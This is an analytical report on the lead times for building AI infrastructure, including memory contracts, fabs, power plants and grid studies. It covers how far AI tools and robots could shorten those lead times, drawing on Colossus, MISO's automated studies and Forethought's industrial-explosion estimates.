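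Three months later, the deposits and other guarantees had risen to $32 billion and the contracted revenue to about $150 billion, according to *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells* in The Standard. Customers had therefore put up about a fifth of the contract value in advance.

Other memory makers have signed similar deals. Samsung's advance payments from customers of all kinds rose 70% in the first half of 2026 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung advances jump 70% amid shift to long-term memory deals*). Supply-chain sources put the share of capacity under long-term contracts at about 70% for Samsung and SK Hynix and 60% for Micron (Han, 2026, *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity*). The 70% share may be partly a target, because Korea JoongAng Daily reported in November that Samsung aims to reach it by 2030 (*Samsung, SK hynix bet on long-term contracts*).

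Mehrotra said in September that these contracts gave Micron enough certainty to spend more than planned in fiscal 2027. The company expects to spend about $25 billion in the first half, compared with $27 billion in all of fiscal 2026. Most of the increase will go into construction, chiefly to make more cleanroom space available from late 2028. Another Micron executive, Manish Bhatia, said new capacity can come online "only so fast".

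SK Hynix has been wary of customers' offers to fund its production lines and EUV machines. According to The Korea Times' *SK hynix flooded with unprecedented offers from big tech firms* (2026), the company already had plenty of cash and feared that a customer would demand lower prices in return. One person involved said there was no spare capacity to assign to anyone. Micron isn't short of money either, since it planned to resume share buybacks in December. More cash is therefore unlikely to speed up either company much, and binding promises to buy are more useful to them.

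Those promises could still fail in a severe glut. A customer that has prepaid 30% still owes 70%, so it gains by walking away if it can buy the same memory elsewhere for less than that 70%. Goldman Sachs estimated in November that ordinary memory prices would have to be 32 to 51% below its forecasts before Samsung's customers gained by leaving, and 38 to 54% below for SK Hynix's. Memory prices fell by about half in 2019, so a gap that large is possible. BNP Paribas now expects supply to catch up with demand by mid-2027, a year earlier than it had predicted. Mehrotra, who has a commercial interest in customers expecting shortages, disagrees and expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.

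Turbine makers use deposits to ration delivery slots. GE Vernova (2026) says customers have often paid 20 to 25% of a gas turbine's price to reserve one, sometimes before hiring a company to build the plant. Such reservations made up 63 of the 116 gigawatts GE Vernova had under contract in June, according to its *2Q 2026 Results & Outlook* (2026).

Governments have subsidized fabs with mixed results. Japan agreed to pay up to 476 billion yen toward TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, where crews worked around the clock and finished the building in about 20 months. The United States awarded Intel up to $7.9 billion for projects in four states, but in 2025 Intel postponed its first Ohio fab to 2030 or 2031 to save cash and match demand. TSMC, by contrast, had customers for the Kumamoto fab, and Sony and Denso invested in it. In 2025 Congress raised its tax credit for fabs from 25% to 35% for projects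 that begin construction by the end of 2026. That deadline encourages companies to start sooner but doesn't necessarily encourage them to build faster.

### How xAI opened Colossus in 122 days

xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis is the best-known case of fast construction in AI. The company says it took 122 days in 2024 to get 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors running there. Projects of that size typically take one to two years, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia says that only 19 days passed between the arrival of the first rack and the start of training.

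xAI saved the most time by moving into an empty Electrolux factory instead of constructing a building. In a 2025 talk, Elon Musk said that suppliers had quoted him 18 to 24 months for the whole project. The factory had about 15 megawatts of power, he said, and the computers needed 150. xAI rented generators to make up the difference and leased about a quarter of the mobile cooling equipment in the United States. It also installed Tesla batteries to absorb the sudden swings in power use that occur when thousands of processors start and stop together.

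xAI postponed much of the rest. The full 150-megawatt grid connection and the air permit for the turbines came in 2025, and the permit's lateness led to the legal dispute with the neighbors. Colossus also opened without the wastewater recycling plant that xAI had promised, so it used the city's drinking water for cooling. The 122 days therefore cover only the time to a working computer, while a conventional schedule also includes permanent power and permits.

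xAI's hurry made commercial sense. An H100 rented for about $2 an hour at the time, so 100,000 of them would have rented for about $144 million a month. Opening in 4 months instead of 18 gained xAI roughly $2 billion worth of computing, probably far more than it spent on rented equipment.

Developers of a much larger site can't copy every part of this. If cooling 150 megawatts took a quarter of the country's mobile cooling equipment, cooling a gigawatt would take more than all of it. There are also few empty factories near a strong power supply. Patel says Amazon has finished some data centers from scratch in eight months. But the first gigawatt at the largest American sites takes between 1 and 3.6 years.

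### Crash programs in other industries

| Project | Usual or planned time | Time achieved | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Liberty ships, 1941–1945 | About 240 days for the first ship | About 42 days on average at full production | Welded sections made in parallel, one repeated design |
| Floating gas terminal at Wilhelmshaven, Germany, 2022 | Several years | About 10 months, with 194 days of construction | A chartered ship, a special law |
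| Santa Monica Freeway repair, Los Angeles, 1994 | 140 days allowed by the contract | 66 days | A daily bonus, work around the clock |

The American government ordered more than 2,700 Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War and paid for many of the shipyards, so the builders did not have to worry about a glut. Workers welded large sections of each ship elsewhere in the yard and joined them on the slipway, which shortened the critical path. Many of the early ships' welded hulls cracked, and a few ships broke in two. Modern steam turbines were scarce because the navy needed them, so the designers chose an old type of piston engine that more factories could make, which limited the ships to about 11 knots. AI companies make a similar trade when they buy gas engines instead of large turbines.

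Builders also improved with practice, but Peter Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001) showed that new equipment explained much of the gain that earlier researchers had attributed to learning. A crash program for AI would likewise need more machinery and more experienced crews.

Germany needed the Wilhelmshaven terminal to replace Russian gas after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Parliament passed a law that waived environmental impact assessments for some floating terminals and sharply shortened the time for objections. The energy company Uniper chartered an existing ship that could turn liquefied gas back into vapor, so crews only had to build the jetty and a pipeline. Uniper had also planned a terminal at the same port until 2021, so some of the preparation was already done. The haste was expensive, and by late 2022 the government's estimate for its floating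 terminals had risen from about €2.9 billion to more than €6.5 billion.

Much of the speed came from using a ship. The same law covered a permanent terminal on land at Stade, Germany, but builders there had to construct large storage tanks. They started in 2024 and planned to open the terminal in 2027, about five years after the law passed.

The freeway repair shows the price of speed most clearly. After an earthquake brought down two bridges, California promised the contractor C.C. Myers $200,000 for every day it saved. The company finished 74 days early, in less than half the scheduled time, and earned a bonus of $14.8 million. The bonus roughly doubled what California paid, since the original bid was $14.9 million.

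### Which steps gave way

Buyers can shorten their wait most easily by buying something that already exists, such as an empty factory, a gas ship or another customer's turbine slot. This can save years, but each purchase leaves less for the next buyer, so it speeds up a single project much more than the whole industry.

Permits also caused less delay where governments wanted them to. Germany changed the law, while xAI started without a permit and dealt with the consequences later. Both approaches put part of the burden on people who lived nearby, but only Germany's protected the builder from a legal challenge.

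Spending on night shifts, bonuses and prefabrication can perhaps halve the time a familiar construction job takes. Suppliers can also shorten production by doing fewer checks, as ASML has begun to do with its EUV machines.

Money has done the least to speed up work that nobody yet knew how to do. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to pay €1.38 billion toward ASML's research and bought 23% of the company for another €3.85 billion. They wanted EUV machines sooner, and machines that could handle larger, 450-millimeter wafers. Chipmakers did not start mass production with EUV until about 2018 or 2019, and they abandoned the larger wafers. ASML might have taken even longer without the money, but it still needed years to solve the engineering problems.

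Money and urgency can only partly speed up the production of wafers and EUV mirrors. Buyers can pay for more production lines and move urgent wafers ahead of others, but the steps must still be done in order.

### Why famous projects are a poor guide

People remember Colossus and Wilhelmshaven because they were fast, and rarely hear about a company that tried to build a data center in four months and took fourteen. Suppose that 100 data centers take 18 months on average, with a standard deviation of five months, and that their construction times follow a bell curve. The fastest would take about five and a half months, even if its builder had no special method. Real projects finish very late more often than very early, so luck probably explains less of Colossus's speed than this example suggests, but it still explains some of it.

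Unusually, records exist for every Liberty ship. The most famous, the *Robert E. Peary*, was delivered about a week after its keel was laid in November 1942, but its builders had prepared large sections in advance to set a record. Even at full production, the average ship took about six weeks.

Ordinary large projects have a much worse record. Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) that only 8.5% of more than 16,000 projects finished both on time and within budget. Urgency isn't enough to achieve both. Meta has as much money as xAI and competes in the same race, yet Epoch AI's 2025 essay projected that Meta's Hyperion data center, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, would be completed in late 2029 or 2030. Hyperion is about ten times the size of the first Colossus, and it needed new buildings and power plants.

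## Which steps AI-assisted design and planning can shorten

AI tools mostly speed up work that people do at a desk, such as engineering design, grid studies and permit applications. The best-documented gain so far is in grid studies, where software has cut the first phase at one large American grid operator from about 20 months to three, although the full process there still runs late.

### Amdahl's law for projects

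Amdahl's law limits what faster desk work can do for a project. If a share p of the critical path goes s times as fast, then

new duration ÷ old duration = (1 − p) + p ÷ s.

Suppose a fab takes 48 months: 12 for design and permits, 24 for construction, and 12 for installing machines and raising output. Design and permits then make up a quarter of the critical path, so p is 0.25.

| Speed of design and permits | Whole project | Time saved |
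|---|---|---|
| As now | 48 months | – |
| 2 times | 42 months | 6 months (12.5%) |
| 10 times | 37.2 months | 10.8 months (22.5%) |
| Unlimited | 36 months | 12 months (25%) |

Doubling the speed already gives half of the possible saving, so the first useful tools matter more than later improvements to them.

The saving shrinks or disappears if something else delays the fab. Suppose the company orders its EUV machines on the first day of the project, and crews need them to start the last 12 months of work, which follow the building's completion. With tenfold faster design and permits, the building is ready in month 25 instead of month 36. If the machines arrive in month 24, the fab is finished the full 10.8 months sooner. If they arrive in month 30, it is finished only six months sooner. If they arrive in month 36, no time is saved, and the completed building stands empty for almost 11 months.

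Design and permitting also include a lot of waiting that software can't remove. If drafting and calculation take only five of the 12 months, and agency review and public comment take the rest, doing the desk work ten times faster saves 4.5 months, or about 9% of the project's length.

### A faster first phase at MISO

The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) runs the grid in a band of states from Minnesota to Louisiana. It studies new power plants in groups, in three phases. In the first phase, engineers used to compile the data for a model of the grid, look for overloaded lines and choose upgrades to relieve them, mostly by hand. They then added the upgrades to the model and checked again, until no overloads remained.

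MISO now does this with SUGAR, a program from the Pittsburgh company Pearl Street Technologies. SUGAR builds the models, calculates the power flows, chooses upgrades according to written rules and estimates their cost. MISO first tried it on a group that its engineers had already studied. SUGAR reproduced the nearly two-year study in ten days, with "largely similar" results, according to FERC commissioner David Rosner in *Commissioner Rosner’s Letters to ISOs/RTOs Regarding Interconnection Automation*. In written answers published by ESIG (2025), an association of grid engineers, MISO reported a 99.2% match with its earlier analysis.

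The gain was smaller in live use. The first phase took about 90 days for the 2023 group of projects, according to *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* (Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues, 2026), a review for an association of clean energy companies. MISO compares this with the 600 days that the same phase took for the 2021 group, which makes the new study almost seven times as fast. It still took far longer than the one day that Pearl Street had promised in pv magazine's *Software will complete first-stage interconnection studies in one day, firm says* (2024).

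Some of the improvement probably came from MISO's new penalty for projects that withdraw during the first phase. About half of the 2023 group left before that phase began. That left 351 requests, compared with 778 in the 2022 group, and a smaller group is easier to study. But much of the improvement came from the software, which, according to Campbell and colleagues, also let MISO solve problems that had been holding up the much larger 2022 group indefinitely.

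SUGAR is AI only in a loose sense. Programs that simulate electronic circuits inspired its calculation methods, and engineers wrote the rules it uses to choose upgrades. The largest measured gain therefore comes from ordinary automation, which grid operators could have bought without any progress in language models. AI may still help by making such software cheaper to write.

If the other phases took no longer than before, the 17 months saved would shorten a typical three-and-a-half-year MISO study cycle by 40%. The saving would be about a quarter of the total time if we include another two years from agreement to operation. That would be a large gain, but cycles are not yet finishing earlier. MISO delayed the 2022 and 2023 cycles again in January 2026, while still using the automated process, according to RTO Insider's *MISO’s 2022 and 2023 Queue Study Cycles Delayed Again*. More delays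 followed in April. In June, the 2021 and 2022 cycles, which were holding up the later ones, seemed "completely stuck" to Campbell and colleagues. MISO formally began the 2022 cycle in March 2023 and now expects to complete it in 2027.

One reason is that the later phases involve different work, including stability studies and studies of the effect on neighboring grids. In April 2025, MISO had no plans to use SUGAR for either type of study. It hoped to finish the first phase quickly enough to leave more time for the other two within the one year it allows for all three.

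Mistakes in the first phase could also cause delays later. Developers use its cost estimates to decide whether to stay, and they pay a penalty if they leave afterwards. Some developers consider SUGAR's estimates less certain than those from other tools. Transmission companies may not have checked every proposed upgrade by then, so a project can still receive a very different bill a year later and withdraw, which changes the results for the other projects.

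### Application checks at PJM and model building at SPP

PJM is using HyperQ, a language-model tool made by Alphabet's Tapestry project, to check applications for missing or faulty information. HyperQ reads applications of up to 6,000 pages in minutes, a task that normally takes weeks, according to Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog*. The time saved reading an application is not the same as the time saved connecting a power plant. PJM (2026) expects HyperQ to shorten its studies but is still evaluating the effect.

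HyperQ could save at most the 91 days PJM allows for reviewing applications at this step, or about 12% of a two-year process. It would save that time only if the review determined when the studies could start, and in 2026 it probably didn't. The application window closed on April 27, and the first study phase began on September 28. In between, PJM had to get an earlier group of projects past a decision point. It also scheduled the release of its summer grid model for August 28 and its winter model for September 11, according to T&D World's *PJM Fast-Tracks 700+ Energy Projects into First Reformed Grid Review*. The studies would have had to wait for these models even if HyperQ had checked every application in a day.

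The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) reports that it cut the time needed to build its starting models from 12 weeks to two, and the average time to process an application from ten hours to five. The first gain is larger, since ten weeks is about 13% of an 18-month study cycle. The second saved about 1,725 hours on the 345 applications in SPP's latest group, less than a year's work for one person.

SPP says the new software was key to clearing its backlog in September 2025. But SPP also extended the application window for one group and skipped the next group, so its queue would have shrunk even with the old tools. SPP measured the savings itself, and nobody has published a comparison that separates the software's effect from that of these schedule changes.

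Changing the rules may save as much time as automating the studies. From 2027, SPP will plan grid upgrades in advance and charge new power plants a fixed fee per megawatt to use them. Engineers will then need to study only each plant's local effects. SPP expects to go from the end of the application window to a signed agreement in 180 days, compared with at least a year under the current process. PJM's plan for a combined 12-month cycle has the same aim. These timelines are also forecasts, but the rule changes address the cause of repeated studies, which Campbell and colleagues say automation alone does not.

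### Using fast studies to find out the cost earlier

Fast studies could help more if developers could run them before applying. Many developers join the queue mainly to learn what a connection will cost, according to ACORE's *Interconnection Barriers Continue and Fundamental Reforms are Needed* (2026), a brief from a trade group for renewable energy. The cost is hard to guess. In the first phase of SPP's latest study, the median cost was $375 per kilowatt, but 37 projects faced more than $1,000. Projects in SPP that pay less than $150 per kilowatt rarely withdraw, but only about 47 of 381 were assigned costs that low.

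A developer who could see a bill of $1,000 per kilowatt in advance would usually not apply, so there would be fewer applicants and fewer projects would drop out halfway. But developers can only estimate their bills in advance if the grid operator publishes its models and lets them reproduce its results, which is why Campbell and colleagues emphasize transparency.

Fast software would also reduce the delay caused by withdrawals that still happen. In the earlier example of four plants sharing a line, two of them got their answer only after three studies of five months each. If each study took ten days and developers had a month to decide after each of the first two, the answer would come after three months instead of 15. Faster computers would hardly shorten the two months of decision time, because developers need it to talk to lenders and customers.

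AI data centers benefit from this mainly through the power plants that supply them. SUGAR could also study requests from large users, but in April 2025 Pearl Street was not working with any utility to do so.

### After the study is finished

Faster studies can no longer help many projects. Since 2020, PJM has signed agreements for 103 gigawatts of new power plants, of which only 23 gigawatts have entered service and 26 have withdrawn, according to POWER's *PJM’s First Reformed Queue Cycle Draws 811 Projects, 220 GW*. The other 54 gigawatts need nothing more from PJM, and their developers name permits as the greatest obstacle. PJM has an interest in pointing this out, because it puts the blame for slow supply growth on others, but the figures are hard to explain otherwise.

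PJM records why these projects change their construction milestones. From 2023 to 2025, permitting accounted for 29% of the changes, supply chains for 23% and testing for 9%. The rest came from other problems at the power plants or the transmission companies. MISO, by contrast, attributes about 40% of delays to transmission companies, 18% to regulation and 8% to supply chains. These shares don't measure how many months each cause added, so they can't be put directly into Amdahl's law. Still, they suggest that removing permit delays alone would not get most of these projects built on time.

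MISO also attributes 11% of the delays to contracts for selling the power, which developers often have to renegotiate because they waited so long in the queue. Faster studies would help reduce these delays by shortening the wait.

### Environmental reviews and reactor licenses

Permit documents seem well suited to language models, because they are long and repeat much of what earlier documents contain. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is building PermitAI, a set of tools to help federal agencies search and draft environmental reviews. In February 2026, the laboratory and OpenAI published a test in which experts judged sections of such reviews drafted by AI agents. They estimated that the agents could reduce drafting time by up to 15%. OpenAI sells the agents, and the estimate covers only drafting.

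Federal environmental impact statements took 4.5 years on average in the 2010s. If half of that time were drafting, which is probably an overestimate, cutting drafting time by 15% would shorten the review by four months, or 7.5%. Better AI agents could save more drafting time, but they would not affect the other half of the review.

Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory announced a similar tool for nuclear power in July 2025. It assembles the engineering and safety reports for a reactor license from existing documents, and engineers then check and correct them. This could save specialists a lot of tedious work. But a large American reactor takes about ten years to build, so finishing the application six months sooner would shorten the project by about 5% at most.

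Once an application for a major air permit is complete, the Clean Air Act gives the agency up to a year to decide, and the public must have at least 30 days to comment. Only the 30 days are a fixed minimum. Much of the remaining time is spent waiting for overworked staff, and AI could help the agency with that at least as much as it helps the applicant. But the agency has to be able to defend its reasoning in court, so it can't simply accept the AI's output.

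Faster drafting does not shorten the time allowed for lawsuits. For projects in FAST-41, the federal program that Congress opened to fabs in 2022, opponents have up to two years after the final permit to sue. Construction can usually continue in the meantime unless a court stops it, but lenders may prefer to wait. Congress saved certain fabs more time than any drafting tool could when it exempted them from federal environmental assessments.

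### More applications and more objections

If applications become cheaper to write, companies may submit more of them. SPP's latest 345 applications would have taken 3,450 hours to process at the old rate of ten hours each. At five hours each, SPP's staff could process 690 applications in the same time, but if companies submitted that many, developers would wait as long as before.

Grid operators use financial requirements to limit the number of applications. A developer can use a language model to write an application in an hour, but still has to put up a deposit and buy the land. MISO's penalty seems to have worked, since half of the 2023 group left before the first phase. Grid operators can also limit the size of a group. MISO capped its 2025 group at about 78 gigawatts, leaving another 31 gigawatts for the next one. Those developers have to wait however fast the software is, although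 shorter cycles would bring their turn sooner.

A flood of applications would probably be a small problem for grid connections, because applicants must pay deposits. Environmental permits are more vulnerable to one, because applying costs relatively little. The 811 applications to the grid operator PJM in 2026 are poor evidence either way, because PJM had not processed new requests for more than four years.

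Opponents of a project can use AI too. In 2025, a British service called Objector began selling residents AI-written objections to planning applications, based on planning policy, for £45. An official who receives 500 such letters has to deal with each argument that might be valid, or risk losing in court. The service's existence doesn't prove that such letters have delayed a power plant or a data center.

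Local opposition was already helping to block energy projects without AI. Between 2018 and 2023, at least 30% of large American wind and solar projects were cancelled during siting, largely because of community opposition and local rules, according to figures cited by Campbell and colleagues. If AI helps opponents write more objections and helps officials sort them, the two effects may roughly offset each other. The delay would then depend mostly on how many objections raise a point that someone is legally required to consider.

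### Masks, recipes and construction schedules

In chipmaking, the best-known speedup is in computational lithography. Light spreads as it passes through a mask, so engineers distort the mask's pattern to get the right shapes on the wafer. Calculating those distortions takes a great deal of computing. Nvidia claimed in 2023 that its cuLitho software made the calculation about 40 times as fast, so that two weeks of computing for a mask could be done overnight. TSMC began to use it in production in 2024.

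Nvidia sells both the software and the processors it runs on. Most of the speedup comes from moving the calculation from ordinary processors to Nvidia's, and AI methods contribute a smaller part. The effect on lead times is modest. If a new chip needs three rounds of masks, one after the other, saving two weeks on each round makes the chip available six weeks sooner. That matters to a chip designer but doesn't shorten the time needed to build a fab.

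AI could do more to speed up the ramp, because engineers spend much of it searching for better machine settings. In 2023, Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, published an experiment in *Nature* in which engineers and algorithms competed to find good settings for a simulated etching step. Each trial had a price. Algorithms working alone usually did worse than the best engineer. When an engineer did the rough tuning and an algorithm finished it, they reached the target at about half the cost of the best engineer working alone.

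This careful comparison has a clear baseline, but it covers only one step in a simulation. In a fab, thousands of steps affect each other, and a wafer still takes months to process. In the invented yield example for a new fab, engineers removed a third of the defects with each pass of wafers and needed 14 months to get from 0.5 defects per square centimeter to 0.1. If AI helped them remove half the defects per pass, they would need 10.5 months. That saves one pass, or 3.5 months, but each remaining pass takes as long as before.

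Claims about construction planning are harder to check. ALICE Technologies, which sells scheduling software, says its customers shorten projects by 17% on average. For a fab that takes 24 months to build, that would save about four months, or 8.5% of the 48-month project. But no two construction sites are the same, so nobody can observe how long a project would have taken without the software, and a vendor has good reason to publicize its best cases. Some gain is plausible, particularly for American crews, who work from more detailed drawings than Taiwanese crews need. Software could produce those drawings sooner and find clashes between pipes before crews install them.

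### More output from what already exists

AI can also increase supply without shortening construction times. If AI helped engineers at a mature fab reduce defects from 0.1 to 0.08 per square centimeter, the yield of a large AI processor of eight square centimeters would rise from 45% to 53%, and the fab would make 17% more working chips from the same wafers. Across six such fabs, this would add about as much output as building a seventh, and it would take months instead of years.

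Gains in yield shorten queues. A supplier with a four-year backlog that raises its output by 17% clears it in 3.4 years. Turbine foundries can shorten their queues in the same way by spoiling fewer blades. These gains are one-off, though, because yield can't exceed 100%, and they add capacity only if the next step in the chain can handle the extra output.

The best-measured example comes from the grid and uses no AI. California's grid operator extensively uses automatic schemes that detect a specified fault and respond at once, for example by disconnecting a power plant. Engineers can then keep less of each line free for emergencies and let more plants share it. The operator says these schemes have made room for about 21,000 megawatts of additional plants. It has started to reach the limit of how complicated the schemes can safely become, and better software might help with this. Cutting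 a data center's power use at peak hours, as Emerald AI did in its Phoenix test, works on the same principle.

The table below lists only how AI could change the duration of each step, excluding these indirect gains. "Reasoning" means that the judgment is based on how the step works rather than on a measured result.

| Step | Present duration | What sets it | What AI could shorten | Strength of evidence |
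|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab: design and permits | 6–14 months | Engineering, agency review | Drafting, calculations | Weak, expert estimates of drafting time |
| Fab: construction and cleanroom | 13–24 months | Crews, order of work | Drawings, schedules | Weak, vendors' claims |
| Fab: machine installation, first wafers | 9–12 months | Connections, wafer cycle time | Order of installation | Reasoning |
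| Fab: ramp | 1–2 years | Repeated passes of wafers | Number of passes | Moderate for single steps, in simulation |
| EUV machine: mirrors | Months | Polishing and measuring | Number of polishing passes | Reasoning |
| EUV machine: assembly and testing | 15–22 weeks | Tests, parts | Choice of tests | Reasoning |
| Power plant: wait for a large turbine | About 5 years | Backlog, blade castings | Little directly | Reasoning |
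| Power plant: air permit | About 15 months | Agency review, public comment | Drafting, checking | Weak |
| Power plant: construction and commissioning | About 33 months | Crews, order of work | Schedules | Weak, vendors' claims |
| Grid: studies and agreement for a power plant | Over 3 years | Withdrawals, repeated studies | Models, power-flow studies, application checks | Strong for the first phase at MISO, weak for the whole process |
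| Grid: load study for a data center | 6–24 months | Calculations, earlier requests | Power-flow studies | Reasoning, from results for power plants |
| Grid: transformers and substation | 2–4 years | Backlog, manufacturing | Little directly | Reasoning |
| Grid: new long line | 10 years or more | Permits, landowners, lawsuits | Route planning, drafting | Reasoning |

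## Whether far more capable AI and robots would remove the limits

AI that could do every office job, or run robots that build factories, would shorten lead times more than today's tools do, but estimates of how much differ widely. An engineer at a Samsung fab thinks such AI would raise growth in advanced chip capacity from 14% a year to about 17 or 18%. Researchers at Forethought, an organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, think robot factories could double about once a year. They disagree mainly about whether today's lead times are close to the shortest that physics allows. Lead times for fabs and EUV machines are probably two to four times that minimum, so growth could be much faster than the engineer expects, but yearly doubling is unlikely at first.

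### Why a chip engineer expects little

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer who builds AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does all office work at ten times human speed. Even if capable humanoid robots arrived at the same time as AGI, the engineer expects capacity for chips of 7 nanometers and below to grow by only 16.8 to 18.2% a year over the next two to three years, compared with a forecast 14% without AGI. After three years, the world would have about 8 to 11% more of this capacity than it otherwise would.

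The main reason is that engineers have to learn from real wafers. A change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, and some defects appear only when a fab runs 1,000 wafers a day. Others leave no trace in the sensor data, so AI can't find them there. AI could analyze each batch much faster, but the next one would still take months. The engineer expects this learning to take one to two years at a leading-edge fab.

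The engineer estimates that assembling an EUV machine takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation in the fab. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and some equipment faults appear only after weeks or months of use. The engineer thinks AI could cut three to six months from the 18 to 38 months of construction by scheduling the work better.

Robots would add little inside a fab, because machines already do nearly everything there except maintenance and repair. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses, so fabs would test robots for months before using them. The engineer estimates that even perfectly reliable robots would raise output by less than 1%. People could fill many of the technician jobs instead, since entry-level training takes only 8 to 10 weeks.

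The engineer knows this work well but calls the forecast "ultimately a guess" and doesn't calculate it from the delays. The forecast also covers too short a period to settle the argument. Most chip capacity that opens in the next two or three years will come from fabs and machines that companies have already ordered, so even extremely capable AI could change little by then, though it could have a much larger effect later in the decade.

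### Checking the forecast against ASML's plans

ASML plans to raise its output of standard EUV machines from 44 in 2025 to about 65 in 2026, a 48% increase without AGI. If chipmakers had about 320 EUV machines at the end of 2025, ASML's plans would increase the total by 20% in 2026, 22% in 2027 and 23% in 2028. All three rates exceed the growth the engineer expects with AGI and robots. The comparison isn't exact, because newer chips need more EUV passes per wafer, but newer machines are faster.

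Assembly time is flexible too. The engineer's figure of four to five months matches the 22 weeks ASML used to need, but ASML is now trying to cut this to 15 or 16 weeks, mainly by testing less. The apparent physical limit was therefore partly a choice about how much to test and how much capacity to build.

The engineer would change the forecast if AGI helped ASML go from making about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years, and would conclude that manufacturing bottlenecks are mostly organizational. ASML might make 110 machines in 2028, a little over half of 200.

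Making 200 machines a year would be very hard. At 15.5 weeks per machine, making 110 a year keeps about 33 assembly cabins busy. To make 200 in the same cabins, ASML would have to finish each machine in about eight and a half weeks. Zeiss would have to make about 3,600 mirrors a year, three times as many as in 2026. The 200-machine target is therefore a poor test of whether AI helps at all, since AI could raise output to 150 machines without reaching it.

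### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own improvement: writing better AI software, designing better chips, and running the robots that build chip factories. In each case, the improved AI would do the next round of work faster.

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible increase |
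|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to bring a new design into fabs and make the chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new fabs | 80% | 10⁵-fold |

Progress accelerates if doubling the work put in more than doubles the result. Forethought thinks chip production is the most likely to accelerate this way, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and better robot designs add to that gain. But chip production has the least room to grow before it reaches physical limits, at least with energy captured on Earth. Forethought calls its numbers very rough, and its percentages leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

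Forethought expects AI to automate software first, because AI companies already have the data and the work is entirely digital. It expects chip research to come later, because much of the knowledge passes from one expert to the next and the experiments are physical. Chip production would come last because it involves many kinds of physical work, from mining to machine repair. The engineer would agree with most of this, and also accepts that AI could improve quickly through software alone. Forethought and the engineer disagree about how fast chip production could grow once AI runs it.

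### Tenfold output from human workers

Robots may not be necessary at first. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, argue that AI could direct human workers through phones with cameras and microphones, and raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Their note, also published by Forethought, multiplies three rough gains:

- AI makes the average worker about as productive as the best, which doubles output.
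- It makes the average company about as well run as the best, which triples output.
- Office workers whose jobs AI has taken move to manual work, which doubles output again.

Together these give a factor of 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to 10. Some readers of the note thought this was too low, because the best workers may be many times as productive as the average.

It looks much too high for chips. Leading-edge fabs already run day and night, and TSMC is one of the best-run companies in its industry, so it can't gain much by copying others. Extra manual workers can't polish EUV mirrors without long training.

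Construction is more promising. If AI could direct American crews to build fabs as fast as Taiwanese crews do, it would save 11 months by Exyte's figures, about twice as much as the engineer at Samsung allows. One method is what an Exyte executive calls "virtual commissioning", which Tom's Hardware describes as modeling the whole plant before construction begins so that planners find problems early.

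### How Davidson and Hadshar get to one doubling a year

The next stage needs robots that can do all the physical work of making more robots, including mining, building factories and producing parts. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast it could double with today's physical technology and unlimited AI workers.

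The method they trust more compares what factories produce with what the factories cost:

doubling time ≈ value of the factories and machines ÷ value they add in a year.

American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note gives both figures in billions, presumably by mistake.) If all that output went into building more factories, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make this two to four times as fast, cutting the doubling time to a year or less.

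Davidson and Hadshar's other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months if it cost $100,000. But that price depends on robot makers renting existing factories, and rapid growth would require new ones, which cost far more. Allowing for this, they raise the estimate to one to two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

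The note's main text says a doubling would take about a year, but its appendix concludes with "a few years, rather than months or decades". The longer figure fits history better. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled in about two years when demand was strong. ASML's planned rise from 44 machines to 110 in three years would be a doubling every 2.3 years.

### Delays that the estimate leaves out

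The main calculation measures output in dollars, which is misleading when supply is short. Micron's revenue more than tripled in fiscal 2026, largely because memory prices rose. By this method, Micron could have expanded its factories several times as fast as before, but higher prices did not make its new cleanrooms open any sooner.

It also leaves out most of the time between paying for a factory and using it. If factories put all their output into building more factories, a lead time of L years reduces their growth to

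g = r × e^(−g × L),

where g is the yearly growth rate and r is the value they add in a year divided by their own value. Growth is slower because the factories that open today were paid for by a smaller industry L years ago. The table assumes that r is 1, the cautious end of Davidson and Hadshar's range, and that builders pay the full cost at the start.

| Lead time | Time to double |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7 years |
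| 1 year | 1.2 years |
| 2 years | 1.6 years |
| 3 years | 2.0 years |
| 5 years | 2.6 years |

The delay slows growth less if builders spread their payments over the construction period. But owners are unlikely to reinvest all the output. If they reinvested a fifth of it, roughly the share that economies reinvest today, doubling would take about five years with a three-year lead time.

Lead times also weaken the acceleration that Davidson and Hadshar expect. They estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the cost of a robot halved, and that the growth rate would then double. With a three-year lead time, halving the cost would shorten the doubling time only from 2.0 years to about 1.5. Robots would have to build factories faster as well as more cheaply to halve the doubling time.

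Both methods leave out several of the longest delays in the chip supply chain, including the wait for permits. Averages for all of American manufacturing, which includes food and furniture, are also weak evidence about specialist suppliers such as Zeiss or the few foundries that cast turbine blades. A first-of-a-kind machine, like Zeiss's 150-ton chamber for measuring mirrors, takes time to design and get working before anyone can copy it. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one slowly improving kind of equipment could hold back everything else.

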